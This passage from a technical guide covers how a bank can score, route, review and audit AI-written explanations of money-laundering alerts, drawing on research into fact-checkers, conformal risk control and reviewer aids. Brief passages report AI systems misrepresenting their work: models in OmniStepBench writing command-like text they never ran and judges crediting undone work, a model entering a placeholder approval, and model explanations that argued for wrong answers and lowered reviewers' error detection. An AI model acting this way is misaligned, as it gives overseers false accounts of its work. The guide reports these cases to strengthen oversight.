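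Experts rechecked 30 claims on which the checker and the original annotators disagreed, taken from ExpertQA, a collection of answers to questions from specialists. Without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the checker on 28. ExpertQA doesn't include its annotators' reasons for their labels, which makes such disagreements hard to resolve. A bank should have its labellers note which record and which words they relied on.

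Huang and colleagues estimate that corrected labels would raise the checker's accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%. But they rechecked only the claims where the checker and the label disagreed, which can only raise the score. A claim that both get wrong in the same way still counts as a success. A fair correction would also recheck a random sample of the claims where the two agree.

### Accuracy on the claims that matter most

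A scorer may do well overall but poorly on the claims readers act on. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this with JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged whether web pages from approved sources supported each claim. They also marked whether the claim answered the question directly (a main claim) or only added related information (a side claim). For the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", a claim about the call itself is a main claim, and one about the hospital bill is a side claim.

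All six models were less accurate on the main claims. The table shows their accuracy when they had the page the annotators relied on.

| Model | Main claims | Side claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 12.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
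| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |

The gap was statistically significant for the first three models in the table. The mix of true, false and undecided claims was nearly the same in both groups, so it does not explain the gap. Side claims were two and a half times as common as main claims, so the overall scores mostly reflect accuracy on side claims. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy (74.6%) but was significantly worse than GPT-5.1 on main claims.

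For the bank, the main claims are those that affect whether to investigate, such as C2, C3 and C4. A scorer can have a good average because it scores the claims about the restaurant and the number of deposits correctly, even if it scores the accusation incorrectly. The bank should therefore have its labellers mark which claims the recommendation depends on, and report results for those claims separately.

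Niwa and colleagues combined the three annotators' labels using a rule that a bank should not copy. If one annotator chose "supported" and the other two found too little information, the final label was "supported". That is reasonable when one person may have found a passage that the others missed. But when everyone has read the same file of four records, such a split is a real disagreement about what the evidence establishes.

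Their labels each took about three minutes and cost $2.50. At those rates, two labels for each of 600 claims would take about 60 hours and cost $3,000, though bank investigators would probably cost more.

The scorer should receive the same input in the test as in daily use. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the two commercial models' results changed little, but all four open models did much worse. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims "supported" when it received only the claim and the deciding passage, and 93% when the question and full answer were added, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence.

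## Choosing what to release, repair, review or audit

Once the scorer has given its verdicts on an explanation, a bank can *release* it to the investigator unchanged, have the system *repair* it, have a person or a stronger scorer *review* it before anyone uses it, or *audit* it later as part of a sample.

| Action | When to choose it | In the bank alert |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Every claim passes, no required fact is missing, and the risk of a fault is below the bank's cut-off | The corrected version, with "may indicate structuring" and the outcome of the earlier alert |
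| Repair | The scorer has located a fault and the file shows how to fix it | Soften C4, delete C5 and correct C6 from R4 |
| Review | The risk is above the cut-off, two scorers disagree, or the fault is too serious to leave to software | The original version, because C5 accuses a customer of a crime |
| Audit | A random draw, whatever the score | Any explanation from the past month |

One explanation can go through several of these steps. A bank should repair the explanation claim by claim, score the new text, and then decide whether to release it. GSAR instead assigns one action to the whole explanation.

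Repair needs a safeguard because a correction can introduce an error. In Masimov and colleagues' cardiology study, the second scorer also flagged 234 of the 284 true errors, but only about half of the supposed false alarms. Requiring its agreement would have prevented 20 of 44 harmful corrections. A bank could therefore let software change a claim only when two scorers agree that it is faulty, and send disagreements to a person.

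### Setting the cut-off by capacity or by cost

The simplest cut-off is the number of explanations reviewers have time to read. If the system writes 400 a day and reviewers have time for 40, they read the riskiest 40. This works with any score that ranks explanations well, even if the scores have no meaning beyond the ranking. But the number reviewed stays the same however many explanations are faulty. On a day when 100 of the 400 are faulty, even a perfect ranking would leave 60 faulty explanations unreviewed.

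The other approach compares costs. Suppose a review costs $6 and a missed error costs $200 on average. Releasing an explanation with a probability *p* of being faulty then has an expected cost of $200 × *p*, so a review is worthwhile when:

*p* > 6 / 200 = 3%

If reviewers catch only 80% of the faults, each review prevents less harm and the cut-off rises to 6 / (0.8 × 200), or 3.75%. An unfounded accusation probably costs the bank more than a wrong count of deposits. If missing one costs $2,000 and reviewers catch every fault, the cut-off falls to 0.3%.

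The cost rule needs scores that are true probabilities, so that about 3% of explanations scored 0.03 are faulty. If a score of 0.03 meant a 10% risk, the bank would accept an expected loss of $20 to save $6. The bank can correct the scores by sorting labelled explanations into bands by score and using the share of faults in each band as the probability. This takes many labels when faults are rare, because three faults in a band of 100 explanations are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%.

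Accurate probabilities do not guarantee a low error rate among released explanations. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) gives the example of a system that is wrong 10% of the time and has the same confidence in every answer. A confidence of 90% would be perfectly accurate, but no cut-off could separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so a bank that wanted an error rate of 5% could not release any of the answers.

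The two rules can also conflict. If the reviewers run out of time when the next explanation in the queue has an 8% risk, releasing it has an expected cost of $16, so the bank has a good reason to pay for more reviews.

### RAGScope: a cheap scorer that decides what to check

*RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a scorer that needs very little computation and no language model can sort answers into those to release and those to review. The scorer measures features such as the share of the answer's words that are missing from the evidence, the longest matching run of words, and the share of numbers that match. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines these features into a risk score.

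Two reported measures show the effect of a cut-off more directly than AUROC does. *Review precision* is the share of explanations sent to review that are faulty. *Accepted risk* is the share of automatically released explanations that are faulty. The test used 2,700 AI-written answers from the RAGTruth benchmark. Answers based on the same source never appeared in both the training and the test data, because such overlap would have made the scorer look better than it was.

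| Task | Faulty answers overall | Review precision, riskiest 10% | Accepted risk, safest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 34.9% | 74.8% | 14.1% |
| Answering questions | 17.8% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 45.6% | 13.6% |
| Writing from structured data | 64.3% | 84.4% | 53.6% |

The review precision is 0.748, but most faults fall outside the review queue. Out of 1,000 answers, about 349 would be faulty. Reviewing the riskiest 100 would catch 75 of them, and releasing the safest 500 would let 70 through. The remaining 204 would be among the 400 answers in between. About half of those 400 would be faulty, so they need a stronger scorer.

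The combined figures also hide large differences between tasks. The AUROC was 0.798 for all answers together but 0.771, 0.682 and 0.663 for the separate tasks. The combined figure is higher because, as with BEACON, it also reflects how well the scorer tells the tasks apart. For text written from structured data, more than half of the "safest" answers were faulty. A bank explanation based on a transaction table is similar, so a bank should set a separate cut-off for each type of alert.

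The scorer was fast, even on an ordinary processor:

| Scorer | AUROC, all tasks | Milliseconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words missing from the evidence | 0.779 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.792 | 3.64 |
| RAGScope | 0.798 | 6.22 |
| DeBERTa entailment classifier | 0.560 | 145.75 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 0.655 | 223.07 |

The slower classifiers did worse, but they were at a disadvantage because DeBERTa received only the three sentences that shared the most words with the answer, and HHEM received a shortened version of the evidence. RAGScope had a higher AUROC than ROUGE-L, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and ROUGE-L did better on text from structured data.

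The scorer's most serious problem was with sources it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues tested a version with fewer features on 14,900 examples from six sources. Its AUROC was 0.879 when the training data included all six. When they trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth, the AUROC averaged 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. On one source it was 0.218, so the scorer usually ranked sound answers as riskier than faulty ones. The share of missing words, which requires no training, did better, at 0.644.

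Training only on labels from the new source recovered some of the lost performance. The average AUROC was 0.639 with 25 labels, 0.665 with 50, 0.675 with 100 and 0.685 with 200. A bank with no labels of its own is therefore safer using an untrained measure than a vendor's trained scorer.

### Conformal risk control

A cut-off that worked on past explanations may have worked partly by luck. *Conformal risk control* is a way to choose a cut-off from labelled examples so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting λ that satisfies:

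*n* / (*n* + 1) × R(λ) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of labelled examples, R(λ) is their average loss under that setting, *B* is the largest possible loss, and α is the limit. For the bank, the loss is 1 if it releases a faulty explanation and 0 otherwise, so *B* is 1 and the rule becomes:

(released errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the bank has 500 labelled explanations and a limit of 5%. With 24 released errors, the left side is 25/501, or 4.99%, which is within the limit, but with 25 errors it is 26/501, or 5.19%, which is over. The bank can therefore sort the 500 explanations from safest to riskiest and place the cut-off just before the 25th faulty one.

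The added 1 stands for the next explanation, which has no label yet. The rule counts it as the worst case, a faulty explanation that the bank releases. If the next explanation comes from the same mix as the other 500, it is equally likely to be any of the 501, so its chance of being a released error is at most 5%. This limit holds even with a bad scorer, but the bank then reaches its 25th error sooner and releases less.

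*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the limit applies on average over possible samples of labelled examples, not to every sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that an image model missed. The share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

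### Errors per explanation handled or per explanation released

The 5% in this example is a share of all the explanations the system handles, including those it holds back. If the cut-off releases 100 of the 500 explanations and 24 of those are faulty, the bank has met its limit, since 24/500 is 4.8%, but 24% of the explanations investigators receive are faulty.

The method works for errors per explanation handled because a stricter cut-off can never increase that rate, but it can increase errors per explanation released. If a cut-off releases 100 explanations, five of them faulty, and a stricter one removes 20 sound ones, the error rate among released explanations rises from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their rule can fail almost completely for losses that can rise as the cut-off gets stricter.

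As a rough remedy, the bank can multiply the limit by the share of explanations it expects to release. To keep accepted risk below 5% while releasing half of them, the bank would set α to 2.5%.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for accepted risk itself. It adds a margin that depends on how far the cut-off moves in the ranking when one labelled example is missing:

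margin = 2(1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*n* + 1), for limits below 50%

*K* is the largest such move, and the bank can estimate its average, E[*K*], by resampling its data. With 500 examples, a limit of 5% and an average move of five places, the margin is 1.9 percentage points. The published bound adds this margin directly to the limit, giving 6.9%. But the proof measures the margin per explanation handled, so a bank that releases half of its explanations should double it. The margin is small when the scorer ranks well, because the cut-off then barely moves.

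Other methods use a confidence limit. For a given cut-off, the bank takes the error rate among the labelled explanations it would release and adds an allowance for chance. A simple version is:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

Here *m* is the number of labelled explanations released, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. With eight errors in 400 releases and δ at 10%, the upper limit is 2% + 6.1%, or 8.1%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 3.2% for the same data, so the choice of formula can determine whether a bank meets a 5% limit. The bank should test cut-offs in order from the strictest and stop at the first failure, to avoid picking a cut-off that passed by luck.

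### When no cut-off can meet the limit

A system that makes too many errors cannot meet a strict limit without holding back much of its output. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share that any method must withhold when a share μ of the outputs is wrong and μ exceeds the limit α:

minimum share withheld = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 20% of the bank's explanations are faulty and the limit is 5% of those released, the bank must hold back at least 15.8% of all its explanations. That minimum assumes the scorer is perfect, so the bank holds back only faulty explanations. With a real scorer, it will also hold back some sound ones.

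Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, scorer and limit, with six open models and limits of 5% to 20%. The tasks included extracting names, filling in structured fields and answering questions. The simple formula certified 51 combinations, meaning it found a cut-off that met the limit with 90% confidence. Two other, more efficient formulas certified 72 and 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the main test data. The main obstacle to certification was the models' error rates, which averaged 46% for extracting names and 62% for answering questions.

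*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a similar pattern on eight benchmarks. At an error limit of 5%, only a benchmark of school mathematics problems had a valid cut-off. Three benchmarks had one at 10%, and all eight did at 20%. On TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, the method released no answers when the limit was 10%. It released 46% of them when the limit was 15%, and 93% when it was 30%. A bank should therefore estimate its overall error rate first. If the rate is far above the limit, improving the writing model will help more than adjusting the cut-off.

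### What breaks the guarantee on real documents

All these methods assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds the condition that the model behind the loss stays fixed. In practice the assumption can fail even when nothing has changed, as Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found with 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were correct. The aim was to accept as many as possible with an error rate of at most 10% among those accepted. Three things went wrong:

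- *Errors came in groups.* Values from the same receipt tended to be right or wrong together, so the labelled sample contained only about half as much information as its size suggested. In half of the test splits, the error rate exceeded the limit.
- *The scorer and the cut-off used the same labels.* The scorer looked better on those labels than on new ones, so the cut-off was too lenient. The error rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of splits. Using separate receipts for the two steps brought the average down to 9.2%.
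- *Too many values had the same score.* A cut-off has to accept or reject all of them together. After one signal failed, the smallest group that any cut-off could accept had an error rate of 11.4%, so the bank-style rule "accept if the risk is below 10%" accepted nothing.

The first two could easily happen in a bank. Ten alerts about one customer rely on the same profile and may repeat the same mistake, so they should count as little more than one example.

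The share of values that Gurram could accept depended on how strong a guarantee was required:

| Guarantee at a 10% limit | Values accepted | Error rate | Splits above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average error rate is within the limit | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, if values are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for grouped errors | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, counting each receipt as one example | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

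The first row also used a better scorer, so the stronger guarantees do not explain the whole drop. Only the last row has realistic assumptions, and its method accepted nothing in almost half of the splits. A bank that tells its auditors the error rate "is controlled at 10%" should say which of these guarantees it means.

People also checked 149 accepted values and found only two wrong (1.3%, interval 0.2% to 4.8%). Gurram attributes the low rate to automatic labels that were too strict, since 21% of the receipt values they marked as wrong were correct. Correcting for this would lower a 10% error rate only to about 8%, so strict labels do not explain the full difference.

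An overall limit also does not protect particular groups. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single cut-off broke the limit for at least one group in 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of questions. A bank could meet its limit on average while most of the errors fell on restaurants and other cash businesses.

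### From cheap scorers to costly ones

A *cascade* runs cheap scorers first and sends only some explanations on to slower, more expensive ones. For the bank, the order might be fixed rules, an entailment classifier, a language model judge, a second judge and finally a person. Each step can cost much more than the one before. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* counts the responses each method generates: none for an entailment classifier, one for a single judge, which first reads the whole source, and five for a method based on repeated sampling. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested checkers of academic citations, found that language models cost about a hundred times as much as fixed rules and were worth the money mainly where faults were common or where people filtered out the false alarms.

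The fastest scorers miss some kinds of error, which affects where they belong in the order. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes one that takes 2.6 millionths of a second per token (a word or part of a word). It looks for words that are far more prominent in a text than their frequency in Wikipedia would suggest. This can reveal an invented name, but it detects reasoning errors in ordinary vocabulary no better than chance. In a file about suspicious deposits, the words in C5 are ordinary vocabulary. A stage like this can send explanations to a stronger scorer, but it should never clear them for release.

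Releasing answers early also limits how many faulty ones the later stages can catch. If the half that RAGScope rates safest were released, about 20% of all faulty answers would go out before a stronger scorer checked them. Even perfect later checks could then catch no more than 80% of the faulty answers.

Releasing explanations early to avoid the cost of a judge makes little sense for a bank. Yu and colleagues paid about one cent per answer for their judge, so judging 1,000 explanations would cost about $10, while human review of 100 would cost $600. Skipping the judge for half of the explanations would save $5, but one more missed error would cost $200. Cascades are more useful when there are millions of outputs or users are waiting for an answer.

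Adding stages helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a software vendor, describes the share of errors that escape as the product of the miss rates at each layer. Two scorers that each miss 10% of errors would then let through 1%, but only if their misses are independent. If the second scorer misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 5% get through. This is another reason to use a different model, or a program that recalculates the figures, for the second check.

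### Faults that override the score

Some faults should send an explanation to review however good its score is. A *hard trigger* is a fixed rule of this kind. For the bank, sensible triggers would be:

- an accusation of a crime that no record establishes
- a claim that a record contradicts
- a citation to a record that is not in the file
- a missing fact from the checklist for that type of alert

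C5 would set off the first trigger even alongside 19 supported claims.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used hard triggers to check a judge. The researchers ran 42 models on 233 tasks that required actions such as searching the web or writing a file, 9,218 runs in all. A language model judged 4,096 of the runs, wholly or in part, and sometimes gave credit for work that the tested model had not done. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to flag runs that had positive scores but weak evidence, such as a run that had written no file. A second judge from another model family reread the full records of the 182 flagged runs and found 143 of the scores unjustified. The researchers set those scores to zero.

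In 86 of the 143 cases, the model repeated the same steps until it reached its length limit. In 26, the judge mistook the answer in its own marking guide for the model's answer. In 20, the model wrote text that looked like a command but never ran one. A program can detect a missing file or command more reliably than a judge can by reading a plausible account of the work.

The second judge had to read only 4% of the judged runs. On a sample of 100 runs, the average gap from human experts' scores fell from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale of 0 to 1. Summed over the sample, the gap fell by 4.9 points, which could come from as few as five runs. The triggers were designed to catch only scores that were too high, so they could not find good work that the first judge had scored too low.

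### Auditing what the bank has released

To measure errors in the explanations it has released, the bank must have people check a random sample. Checking only those with the worst scores would miss errors the scorer cannot detect.

Suppose auditors check 300 released explanations and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. One error in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

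The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit is about 1.2%. Even an error rate of 1% can be expensive. In every 100,000 explanations, 1,000 would be faulty, and at $200 each they would cost $200,000.

The number of explanations the bank releases hardly affects the sample size it needs, but it needs a larger sample if it wants a separate error rate for each type of alert. If the 300 sampled explanations cover ten types equally, each type has 30, and finding no errors in a type shows only that its error rate is below about 10%. The bank should therefore take larger samples of the types where an error would do the most harm.

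### When the data change

A cut-off can stop working when the bank updates its writing model, changes a policy or starts to monitor a new kind of account. Kotte tested an extreme case by setting cut-offs on one dataset and using them on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the cut-off after each result did no better, because at least 40% of the outputs in every new dataset were wrong.

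Adjusting the cut-off did help with gradual change. Kotte set the cut-off on earlier material and tested it on later material. A fixed cut-off exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases, while an adjustable cut-off exceeded it in only 1.

The adjustable method learns only from outputs it has released. Kotte proved that no method with this restriction can guarantee a limit on accepted risk under every possible change and still release anything. A monitor that also learned from withheld outputs stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers, mostly by withholding nearly everything it could not certify. Where the limit was achievable, the monitor released between 65% and 97% of outputs. A bank can collect both kinds of outcome, because reviewers label the explanations it withholds and auditors label a random sample of those it releases.

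The bank should also track the share of claims that the scorer flags, the mix of verdicts and the review precision for each type of alert. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, but steady numbers do not rule out a problem, because the scores would not change if the writing model began to make a kind of error that the scorer cannot detect.

A monthly audit would eventually reveal such a change. Suppose the bank audits 300 released explanations a month and raises an alarm if it finds seven or more errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the bank would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 3%, it would raise an alarm in about 80% of months.

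When the bank replaces the writing model, the search software or the scorer, it should send every explanation to review, without waiting for an alarm, until it has enough new labels to reset the cut-off. The 50 to 200 labels that restored some of RAGScope's ranking would not be enough for a strict limit. At a limit of 1%, conformal risk control needs at least 99 labelled examples before it can release anything, because with fewer the added 1 alone would exceed the limit.

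## What the reviewer sees and what the audit record keeps

A flag on C4 is useful only if it helps the investigator judge the claim better. Anything the bank shows beside an explanation can make people check it more or less carefully. In two experiments, aids that saved readers time also led them to accept more wrong answers.

### Source text or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people from an online panel check answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as the location of a study or its main finding. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by mixing in "plausible but incorrect" versions written by the model. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and a third saw another model's explanation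 of the answer.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

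The last two rows follow from the second and third. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people catch is:

share caught = (correct judgements − answers accepted + 0.3) / 0.6

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but people with the model's explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the other groups. They did not notice the problem, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. People trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the article or the paragraphs, but their trust in the AI that had written the answers did rise.

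The study's design probably made the explanations more misleading than a scorer's reasons would be. Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify each answer, so it often produced arguments for wrong answers, although participants expected it to check the answers. A scorer that looks for faults would produce such arguments less often. But when it wrongly passes a claim and gives reasons, the reviewer still reads an argument for something false. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and trained investigators may be harder to persuade.

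The harm was mostly in complex answers. On short answers, such as a place name, the three groups were about equally accurate. On lists and summaries, people with the model's explanation accepted far more answers and were less accurate than people with the full article. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is a concern for the bank because C4 and C5 interpret several facts, while C1 only reports a total.

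Overall accuracy can hide the harm when faults are rare. At the rates in the table, reviewers of 1,000 explanations, 50 of them faulty, would make these mistakes:

| Aid | Faults missed | Sound explanations rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 13 | 86 | 90% |
| Three paragraphs | 10 | 151 | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 30 | 18 | 95% |

The model's explanation would give the highest accuracy but let through three times as many faults as the paragraphs. People may behave differently when faults are this rare, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They still show why a bank should measure missed faults and wrongly rejected explanations separately.

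### Highlighted facts

Highlighting had a similar effect in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). In this method, a language model repeats the question, marks its key facts, and marks where the answer uses them. Software then shows each fact and its uses in the same colour. In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to maths or reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either highlighted answers or the same kind of answers without highlights.

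| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47 | 62 |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers | 55% | 72% |

Results varied widely between students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The drop probably occurred because the highlights show that an answer mentions the right facts, but not that it uses them correctly. C4 would look well sourced under this method, since the deposits appear in R1 and structuring appears in R3.

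Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. By their figures, this holds when fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. However, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Among 1,000 explanations with 50 faulty ones, highlights would prevent about 54 wrongful rejections but let through about nine more faults. If each missed fault costs the bank $200, as in the earlier example, the extra faults cost about $1,740. The highlights would save money only if each wrongful rejection cost more than $32, not counting about four hours of saved reading time.

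### What to show beside a claim

Both experiments favour giving reviewers the evidence itself and not an argument for the answer. For C4, the screen could show:

- *Claim:* "The pattern proves structuring."
- *Record:* R3, with the words "may indicate" marked, and the deposit table from R1.
- *Type of fault:* overstatement.

What the reviewer checks depends on the type of fault. For an overstatement, the reviewer compares the verb with the one in the policy. For C5, an unsupported jump, they look for any record that ties the money to a crime. For C6, they read R4. The whole file should be one click away, because a reviewer who sees only R1 and R3 can't learn about the earlier alert.

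For claims that pass, it is probably safer to show the record without a green tick or a reason for the verdict. A reviewer who sees a tick may not read the record, and any faults the scorer missed are among these claims. An overall score, such as 0.95, carries the same risk, although neither experiment tested a numerical score. The bank can still use scores to choose which explanations to review within its budget, without showing the scores to the reviewer.

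The bank can test its screen by planting known faults in a small share of the review queue, including some that the scorer flags and some that it misses. If the bank randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without flags, it can compare how often the two groups catch each kind of fault and how often they reject sound claims. If flags help reviewers catch the faults the scorer flags but make them worse at catching the ones it misses, the flags are making reviewers depend on the scorer. Someone must remove the planted faults before an investigator acts on them.

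### Keeping each failure visible

*From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) describes a monitoring system that keeps faults separate. South Korean tenants often pay a large deposit that the landlord must return when the lease ends, and a public institution guarantees the repayment. The system forecasts next month's rate of failed repayments for each region and housing type, and a language model writes a report on the forecast for an analyst.

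Before the model writes anything, a program sets the facts the model may use. These include the forecast, the recent average, the main drivers, comparable past cases and warnings about small samples. The program also sets the direction, which is "up" if the forecast is at least three percentage points above the average of the last three months, "down" if it is at least three points below, and "flat" otherwise.

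Automatic checks then compare the finished report with these facts. They cover the direction, key numbers, units, how each driver changes over time, leftover drafting text, and claims the facts do not support. Each failure produces its own flag, which the analyst sees even if the report reads well or has a high overall score. The analyst then accepts, revises or rejects the report.

A report can pass every check and still mislead a hasty reader. In one of Kim's examples, the forecast was 23.71% and the recent average 32.92%, so "down" was correct. But the average loan-to-value ratio was still 87%, which was a good reason to keep the area under review. An analyst who saw only the direction could have closed the case, even though the report included both facts.

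Fixing the facts in advance made the reports more accurate. Kim tested eight language models on 24 synthetic cases. When the models received raw data, 71% of the full reports gave the exact figures behind the direction. This rose to 88% when the models received the fixed facts, and to 100% when they also received an outline. The share of reports that mentioned the most important period rose from 22% with raw data to 62% with the fixed facts and 91% with the outline added.

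Kim also surveyed 51 analysts and other practitioners who had read a sample report. About 90% agreed that it was easy to check, but only 63% agreed that it helped them detect errors or overstatements, the lowest rating of any item. Even the 63% may overstate how much the report helped, because the survey recorded opinions rather than how many errors people found, and participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues felt just as confident when they were missing more errors.

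### Real citations that fail as evidence

A reviewer who finds that a cited record exists may wrongly assume that it supports the claim. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) shows how widely existence and support can differ. He tested three language models on simulated company reviews of new software, such as procurement, legal and security checks. For each review, the model had to return a decision, the problems it found, the actions required and excerpts from the evidence.

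The models failed on evidence in 127 of the procurement reviews, although all 205 entries they cited in those reviews came from sources they had read. Some excerpts left out the deciding fact, and others combined values from different records. Some were genuine spreadsheet rows that failed because the rules required a different source. The decisions were mostly right. GPT-5.6 Luna made the correct decision in 96% of procurement reviews but met every requirement in only 33% of them.

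Some of the failures were trivial. In one review, Gemini 3.8 Flash copied two correct values in the wrong order and failed for that reason alone. Across all types of review, 690 had failed on evidence. When Canale accepted differences in order and number format, 159 of them passed. A single "evidence failed" flag would therefore mix clerical problems with missing proof. The bank should record three separate results for each citation:

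1. Does the cited record exist in the file?
2. Do the quoted words appear in it?
3. Do those words establish the whole claim?

A program can answer the first two questions, but the third needs a scorer or a person. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, separates the second question from the third in an audit of 56,198 web pages. Language models raised 35,998 possible problems, each with a quotation, and a program found the quoted words on the page in 87% of cases. Möller stresses that a match confirms only that the words occur there, not that they are correct. The program could not match another 4,631 quotations, and the system kept these marked as unmatched so that an auditor can see how often quoting failed.

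### What the audit record must hold

For someone to repeat the check months later, when the bank may have replaced its language model, it has to save:

- the records exactly as the system retrieved them, with their versions, the time and the search that found them
- the decision and every version of the explanation, from the first draft to the final text
- the versions, settings and full prompts of the models that wrote, split and scored the explanation
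- each claim, the records and words the scorer relied on, its verdict and its original output
- the cut-offs, fixed rules and bank policies in force at the time
- the route the explanation took and the reason for it, including any random selection for audit
- what the reviewer saw, what they decided and why

The last item includes the screen because the choice of aid can change a reviewer's judgement. For C4, the entry might read:

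| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as written | "The pattern proves structuring." |
| Records compared | R1 and R3, retrieved 17 March, 09:12 |
| Citation checks | Records exist: yes. Quoted words found: yes. Whole claim established: no. |
| Words relied on | "may indicate" (R3) |
| Verdict | Overstated: wording at level 3, evidence at level 1 |
| Scorer | Model version 2.1, prompt version 7 |
| Suspicion score | 0.50, above the flag cut-off of 0.45 |
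| Route | Whole explanation sent to review, because C5 accuses the owner of a crime without evidence |
| Shown to reviewer | Claim, R1, R3 and type of fault, with no overall score |
| Argument for the claim | R3 does link this pattern to structuring |
| Reviewer's decision | Changed "proves" to "may indicate" |
| Reviewer's reason | No record shows why the owner split the deposits |

The entry includes the cut-off because the same suspicion score of 0.50 would not have produced a flag at a cut-off of 0.65. Including the argument for the claim follows Möller, who requires a review of counterarguments before anyone publishes a finding. It also makes the reviewer's reason more informative than "agreed with the scorer".

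The audit record needs to keep the scorer's original output as well as its settings, because the same settings can produce a different result. Canale ran 15 of his projects three times with each model, at the setting that makes output least random. Gemini passed every review for 12 projects in the first run, 12 in the second and 11 in the third, but only nine projects passed all three times. An auditor who reran the scorer on C4 might therefore get a different verdict from the one the reviewer saw.

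The record must also show when a step did not finish. In one of Canale's tests, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had to submit its answer before finishing the review, so it entered a placeholder approval when the right decision was a refusal. If the bank's scorer times out, the record should show the timeout, and the explanation should go to review instead of passing by default.

A complete record preserves the unfounded accusation in C5 along with the correction. The bank should mark rejected claims clearly and limit who can read them, so that nobody later copies the accusation into another case.

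### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives credit scoring as an example. The annex has no entry for software that sorts a bank's money-laundering alerts, so the duties would apply more clearly if the bank used its system to assess loan applicants.

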